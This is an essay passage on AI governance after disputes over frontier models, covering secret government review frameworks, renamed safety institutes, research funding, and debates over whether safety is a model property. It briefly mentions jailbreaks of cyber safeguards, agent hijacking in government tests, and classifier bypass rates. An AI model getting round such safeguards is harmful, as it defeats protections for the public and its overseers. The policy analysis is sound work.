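Progress since then has been modest. Anthropic opened a program that lets anyone report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the program for letting researchers publish their findings after coordinating with the company, but notes that the program pays nothing and excludes subjects such as biological weapons. Most other laboratories don't accept reports of jailbreaks. On August 3, the five senators were still asking the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable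 risk, and whether it would treat developers with comparable models alike.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It said it did so at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. After negotiations with officials, OpenAI announced a general release in July, and Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Yet a source had told Axios in June that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model. If officials can delay a release without making a formal decision, a company has nothing to appeal.

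The arrangement was formally voluntary, but companies had seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

The White House finished the framework in early August and presented it to selected companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). It did not publish the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the contents, citing sources. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During a review of up to 30 days, which involves officials from several agencies, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment,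 limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Under the June order, the NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models are covered.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to justify by risk alone because nobody can recall an open model or add a classifier to every copy. The exclusion does have practical reasons. Washington can't make Chinese developers submit their models, and reviewing only American open models might drive users to Chinese ones. But officials might then examine a closed model for a month and leave an equally capable open one alone, only because of how its developer distributes it.

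Keeping some tests secret makes sense, partly because a published test could show attackers which abilities worry officials most. That doesn't explain why the government should hide who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can object. A White House official told Axios only that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

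On September 9, a coalition that included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by ARI (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. They warned that a process known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories, and that early access to models gives the government power to restrict what the public can use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that the administration had not released the framework. While it stays secret, outsiders can learn how officials handle a new model only from what the developer or the government chooses to tell them.

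## What the framing does to safety research

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale partly by promising research, most of it on testing and strengthening safeguards and little on who should control them. Critics of AI safety have long suspected a general pattern like this, in which researchers work on safeguards and neglect control when people argue about control as though it were a matter of broken safeguards.

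It is reasonable to suspect that the framing affects which problems researchers work on, but this is hard to test. A problem can also attract researchers because it is urgent, easy to measure or well paid, so a test would have to show that the problem gained or lost researchers because of how people described it. Companies and governments certainly moved staff, money and access from one subject to another during these disputes, but their reasons are usually much less clear.

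### Staff and computing power

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from various teams. This is the clearest shift of effort in any of the cases. The June dispute can't have caused it, because Amazon's researchers had not yet reported anything. The more likely reason is that the company was preparing to sell the public a version of a model that it thought could hack better than almost any human expert.

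Anthropic did not say how many people moved or what they had been doing. Expanding the team from 10 people to 20 would have taken few people from the company's other research, while expanding it from 100 to 200 might have stopped several projects. The change enlarged safety research as a whole if the newcomers had been building products, but if they had been studying how models deceive their testers, it only shifted people from one kind of safety research to another.

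Anthropic's promises at the end of June are more closely linked to the dispute. It said it would set up dedicated teams to work on priorities it shared with the government, provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and have technical staff work alongside government evaluators. It was also creating a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It promised to send officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to contribute tests and tools that the government could apply to other developers.

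Some of this would have happened anyway. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release and suggest safety improvements. But the government now has more say in what some of Anthropic's researchers study. Anthropic also called for strong regulation and a transparent process for government involvement in releases, but it did not say that any of the new teams would work out how that process should operate.

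One good reason for these priorities is that safeguards have to work whoever sets the policy. Suppose Congress debated for a year and then banned models from helping anyone attack a hospital. The ban would achieve little if attackers could easily get around the classifier that enforced it, and engineers can improve the classifier without waiting for the debate to end. People who are good at training classifiers may also be bad at designing appeals procedures. If nobody at a company is studying who controls use, the company can double its safeguard staff without taking anyone away from that work.

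### The institutes' new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

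Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He also told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned". The criminal misuse team was new, but the renamed institute's publications could show whether the rest of its agenda changed too. It did if many of them had dealt with bias before February 2025 and such work then stopped, whereas if few had, the announcement described an existing division of labor.

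Kyle said that the institute's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This is an odd distinction to draw to keep testers out of politics, because a tester can measure whether a model gives different loan advice to people with Nigerian and English names while somebody else decides which differences are unacceptable. Testing for jailbreaks depends on the same kind of decision, about which requests are harmful.

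In June 2025 the US institute became CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop wrote that the center's main role looked "more or less the same", and it continued to evaluate models and their weaknesses. It still worked on a politically sensitive subject, measuring how often DeepSeek repeated Communist Party narratives.

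### Contract terms and canceled grants

Changes to research agreements probably matter more than changes of name, because research partners have to sign the agreements. In March 2025 NIST, the institute's parent agency, sent partners a revised agreement telling them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The earlier version had encouraged them to look for discriminatory behavior in models. The article does not reproduce the agreement, so its exact wording is uncertain. But *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also reported that the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. That July the administration told NIST to remove references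 to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*.

These changes in what the government asked for are documented, but how much they changed the research is harder to say. A scientist who deletes "fairness" from a project description may run the same experiments as work on accuracy, or may drop the project because it no longer seems likely to get funding.

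In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium, which had begun with more than 280 organizations. FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing trend away from safety, but NIST said that much of the earlier work would continue, and it restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups still studies misinformation, leaked information and faulty reasoning so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. The administration had told NIST to remove misinformation from the risk guide, but the subject apparently remained acceptable when treated as a fault in a tool the government wants to use.

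Academics who studied misinformation as a problem of public debate fared worse. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic research in the United States, began canceling grants on the subject. The agency said it would not support efforts to combat misinformation that could be used to restrict constitutionally protected speech.

Here a whole field did lose money because officials considered its research political, not because of technical framing. This supports a common objection to asking safety researchers to be more openly political, which is that they could lose public trust and funding. A young researcher who saw those grants canceled might well describe the next project as a study of robustness. If many did so, technical language would be partly a result of political pressure. That is plausible, but nobody can establish it from the canceled grants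 alone, since the administration might have ended the work however researchers had described it.

### What a definition can leave out

Researchers also narrow the subject themselves when they define it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. They divide the risks into four areas:

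- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realizing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it.

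The plan covers misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each may need its own approach, and because a developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions. Leaving these risks out isn't technification in Hansen and Nissenbaum's sense. The researchers call technical work "only half of the picture" and say it needs effective governance alongside it. They also leave out mistakes, which are as technical as anything in the plan, because they expect ordinary testing to deal with most of them. They point out that if engineers learn to train models toward any chosen target, regulators will be able to set targets that would otherwise be too vague to enforce.

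The plan's definition of misuse depends on what the developer wants, which raises a harder problem than the plan's scope does. Suppose a government agency uses a model to piece together the movements of millions of its own citizens. Under the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon, that would have been misuse. If another developer had agreed to any lawful use, and the law allowed the program, the same act with the same effects would not be misuse. It would not be misalignment either, since the model would be doing what its developer had accepted. At most it would be a structural risk, which the plan does not cover.

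Rogaway (2015), in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, found a similar choice in differential privacy, a mathematical method for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The usual setup treats the people asking questions as the adversary and the database's owner as trustworthy. Rogaway objected that the owner is often the main threat, along with anyone who steals the data or obtains it through a secret government program. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, replied that the mathematics does not require this setup, and that people can keep their own data and compute the answers jointly. Rogaway accepted this but expected that people would still use a central owner because of cost and convenience.

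A developer's researchers naturally define misuse as harm that the developer forbids. Engineers could instead define it as harm that a law, a contract or a regulator forbids, and many of the same safeguards would still work. Using the developer's definition causes no problems as long as everyone agrees with the developer, but in the Pentagon dispute the customer disagreed.

### Does measurement narrow the agenda?

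People who study AI may also prefer to study what they can score. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites several relevant reviews. One compared the topics in 43 national AI strategies with those in international AI indices and found social impact underrepresented in the indices. Another examined just over 100 safety evaluations and concluded that no single one could reliably measure an AI system's effect on society. For example, a tester can count a model's false statements but can't easily tell whether a large number of them have changed what voters believe.

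A third review covered 254 papers on "responsible AI" and found that researchers mostly defined it by qualities of the system, such as explainability, security or privacy protection. Fourie takes this as a sign that the field concentrates on making systems predictable and controllable. But the review counted definitions, which are an indirect guide to the problems researchers choose. For example, a researcher who defines responsible AI as explainable AI might work on helping people challenge loan refusals.

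Measurement can also restrain powerful people. EFF's code-breaking machine discredited official claims about DES, and CAISI's tests of a later Chinese model undercut its own department's sweeping statement about foreign AI. A shared severity scale might have restrained both sides in the Fable 5 dispute. Without shared measurements, the people in charge can describe a danger however they like, so researchers who develop good measurements help both sides of a dispute about authority.

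### Access for testers

What researchers can study depends on which systems they can use and on what terms. The early access that Anthropic promised the government in June will let officials test things that outside academics can't. Anthropic invites anyone to report cybersecurity jailbreaks, whereas Midjourney banned the artist who was looking for copied pictures. The two companies are too different for a fair comparison, but they illustrate how companies might favor research on jailbreaks, which they can fix, over research on copied pictures, which may lead to a lawsuit.

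The government attaches conditions too. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) allow members only one prescribed public statement about the consortium. Members may share other material about NIST's AI work only if NIST published it first, and they should send NIST drafts of any planned op-ed for clearance. NIST has a fair reason to control the use of its name, because a company could otherwise present its membership as official approval of its products. But the same rules would make it hard for a member to say publicly that the consortium was neglecting an important subject. There is no evidence that anyone has kept quiet for this reason, but outsiders would probably not know if someone had.

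*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that outsiders should lead tests of how much harm an attacker could do with a model's ordinary abilities. In their view, developers have little incentive to find out, because if the answer were alarming and no patch could change it, they would have to admit that they were knowingly releasing something dangerous. Anthropic did publicize Mythos's hacking ability, so developers do sometimes disclose such dangers, although the publicity also advertised the model to defenders.

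### Rogaway's two papers

Rogaway gives the most concrete evidence that framing can sort researchers into separate groups. He started with two papers from the early 1980s that had been cited about equally often. David Chaum had proposed a way to hide who emails whom. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had given a precise mathematical definition of secure encryption. For each paper, Rogaway then looked at the ten most cited papers that cited it.

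| | Goldwasser and Micali (1982) | Chaum (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by October 2015 | 3,818 | 4,481 |
| Where the ten papers appeared | Nine at leading conferences on cryptography, security or theoretical computer science | None at a conference or journal focused on cryptography |
| How their authors introduced the problem | As a scientific question | As a social or political need |

The two lists had no conference or journal in common. Rogaway concludes that considerations outside science helped to decide which problems the field adopted. He rejects the explanation that only one of the two problems was mathematical, because researchers eventually gave Chaum's problem a formal treatment, though it took them more than 20 years. Cryptographers quickly accepted another problem, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their data, even though it was harder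 to formalize and its first papers lacked definitions or proofs.

Twenty papers are a small sample, and Rogaway judged their tone himself, knowing which group each belonged to. He also describes "a mountain of work" on private messaging by people outside the core of cryptography. His comparison therefore shows that the subject moved to a different community, not that people stopped studying it. Still, a drawback of the move was that few of the resulting systems drew on the theory that cryptographers were best at.

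Rogaway also suspected that funding favored harmless subjects. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without reading it, attracted enormous effort despite doubtful practical value. In 2014 a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, imagined the government using it to collect everyone's data in encrypted form and search it with a court's approval. Rogaway thought that funding such research gave mass surveillance political cover. An NSA employee who attended a cryptography conference in 1992 reported, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes." The remark shows that the problems academics chose suited at least one person at the agency, but not that the agency influenced their choice.

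If AI research has divided in the same way, work on who controls AI systems may be appearing in journals of law and political science. A count of papers at machine learning conferences would miss that work and make the question look more neglected than it is. A better study would sample papers from all these fields and have readers classify each one by the problem it addresses, without knowing its date, funder or place of publication. Researchers could then check whether the share of papers on each problem changed after events such as NIST's new terms of March 2025.

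Critics often claim more than such evidence supports. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that warnings of catastrophe from company leaders draw attention away from the harm AI does now. They point out that the people who issue these warnings also profit from making AI sound powerful. That is a good reason to examine the warnings carefully, but to show that they divert attention, Luccioni and LaCroix would also need evidence that researchers or regulators would otherwise have worked on present harms.

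### Is a reliable model a safe one?

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of software-based systems at Delft University of Technology, thinks the field has confused safety with reliability. He wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) in response to the International AI Safety Report, a report by 96 experts. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he treats reliability as something a single component can have, and safety as a property of the software, operators, rules and surroundings taken together.

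He argues that a reliable component isn't enough for safety. A face recognition system that makes fewer errors would help a government persecute a minority more efficiently. He also argues that safety doesn't always require reliable components. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get new measurements during a flight and train for sudden changes. An engineer who only tried to improve the forecast would overlook most of what keeps passengers safe.

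Both points are right, and the first is close to security specialists' objection to Apple's photo scanner. But Dobbe also concludes that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Without a context, nobody can guarantee safety, but people can still make useful comparisons. CAISI easily hijacked DeepSeek's agents, for example, and that weakness would be a disadvantage in almost any job that involves reading strangers' email. Dobbe's advice to use simpler, specialized models in dangerous settings would help a hospital or a power company, but not a public chatbot whose users can ask it for anything.

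He is also a little too harsh on the international report, since he acknowledges that it covered job losses, market concentration and privacy and recommended methods from his own field. His stronger criticism is that its section on solutions dealt mainly with technical ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor approach the same problem through misuse. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. They recommend putting most defenses outside the model, such as in email scanners, and looking at an account's whole history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's intentions than one does.

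They make exceptions for a few kinds of output that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. At first they also included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. They then reasoned that many developers sensibly block all nudity, because people lose much less from that than from a ban on emails. So even a technical rule about what a model should refuse depends on how much its mistakes harm different people.

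Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed exceptions and said that work on models was not useless, so they disagree with Cullen less than the two titles suggest.

The phishing example is also weaker now. A chatbot in 2024 might have written only the email, but an AI agent in 2026 can also build the fake login page and collect the passwords, so it has much more of the context. It still can't always tell whether it is working for a thief or for a company testing its own staff. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, but they wrote that more than two years before Mythos 5. The developer of a model like Mythos 5 has good reason to build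 safeguards into it, even if it can't rely on them alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people still treat safety as a property of models because it is convenient. If it were one, companies could tell when a model was safe to release, researchers could apply the methods they know, and courts could tell whom to hold liable. The idea is also convenient for the rest of society, which would otherwise have to spend time and money on defenses outside the model. A simpler reason is that a developer can change its model but not the world's email servers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on a model's general behavior "upstream" and the assessment of a system in a particular use "downstream". AI companies mostly do upstream work, while questions about which customers may use a model, and for what, come up mainly downstream.

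### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute are more worried about who sets the standard a system must meet. They start with the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy the engineer's job ended with the estimate.

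Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of making the decision as well, and of hiding this by changing what established terms mean. In other industries a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Shah and colleagues define it as an argument "that a system is safe", leaving out the use and the setting. Khlaaf and West fear that military buyers will hear the familiar term and assume that someone has applied the usual standard. Shah and colleagues do admit that researchers can't yet say how the difficulty of breaking a model's safeguards relates to the overall risk.

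The older standards don't transfer easily, however. Khlaaf and West cite Safety Integrity Levels, which rate a protective system by how often it fails when needed. At the lowest level it may fail up to one time in ten, and at the highest no more than once in 10,000. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, which would put it at the second-lowest of the four levels. But unlike a shutoff valve in a chemical plant, a classifier faces people who keep looking for ways around it. AI developers therefore had a legitimate reason to look for other methods, but not to call them by the old names.

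Khlaaf and West are most convincing about military use. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its type, rather than certifying vehicles as safe in general. Yet the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate models for defense, tested their general capabilities before a new office for "rapid" experiments replaced it. High scores on general puzzles are weak evidence that a model can tell an ambulance from an armored car at night.

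Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they say AI companies are the ones lowering standards. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted contract terms that let it make that decision. It is also hard to show that anyone relaxed the accepted limit on risk for AI when, as Khlaaf and West themselves say, nobody had agreed on one.

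The dispute supports their complaint about procedure, because a company and a department bargained over these limits in private while Congress took no part. But Starr's principle doesn't clearly favor Anthropic. He might have told Amodei to report how often Claude fails and leave the rest to the government, which is close to what Hegseth demanded. But Starr also expected elected representatives, regulators and experts to settle such questions through public deliberation, and Hegseth, a single cabinet secretary, issued an ultimatum instead.

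### Three problems that need more researchers

If a government customer promises not to use a model for mass surveillance, somebody has to be able to check that it keeps the promise. Anthropic had no direct way to check this with Claude Gov. Existing work helps only in part. Shah and colleagues discuss monitoring and access restrictions, but mainly for users whom the developer can watch and cut off. Proposals to make chips report their location would verify where a chip is but not what it is doing.

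Inspectors with security clearances who answer to neither side could read a random sample of the customer's prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 broke the terms, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Cryptographers know how to make a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. But an agency could keep forbidden work out of the log by using another system, or split it into thousands of requests that each look innocent. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as surveillance and who judges it. To make progress, cryptographers and lawyers would need to work on the problem together.

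Appeals against refusals need similar attention. Social media companies have for years let users challenge the removal of their posts, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to handle such complaints. That experience should be useful to AI companies. Anthropic promised a team to take jailbreak reports at any hour, but its June commitments include no comparable way for people to complain when it blocks their legitimate requests.

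Such a procedure might not cost much. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 coding requests a day, users appeal against 1% of them, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each appeal. That is a little over eight hours of work a day, or about one full-time employee. Deciding what proof the reviewer should ask for is harder. A penetration tester would have to prove that a client had authorized the work, perhaps by showing a confidential contract, and a student practicing at home would have no contract to show. Researchers could test which kinds of proof honest users can provide and criminals can't easily fake.

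The third problem is who should set the thresholds. Fourie proposes a framework in which officials first agree on the rules of the discussion, then let people argue about what an AI system does to society, and finally make a decision for which someone is accountable. Its value will depend on whether a government can use it under pressure. None of the NIST consortium's six groups works on who decides how much risk is acceptable. That is appropriate for an agency that specializes in measurement, but it means some other body has to take on the question, and the White House has so far kept its own framework for reviewing models secret.

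The encryption dispute suggests one way to do it. Most members of the National Research Council's committee could see the secret evidence. The committee published both its findings about what was technically possible and its reasoning about what to allow, so that people who disagreed could say exactly where they disagreed.
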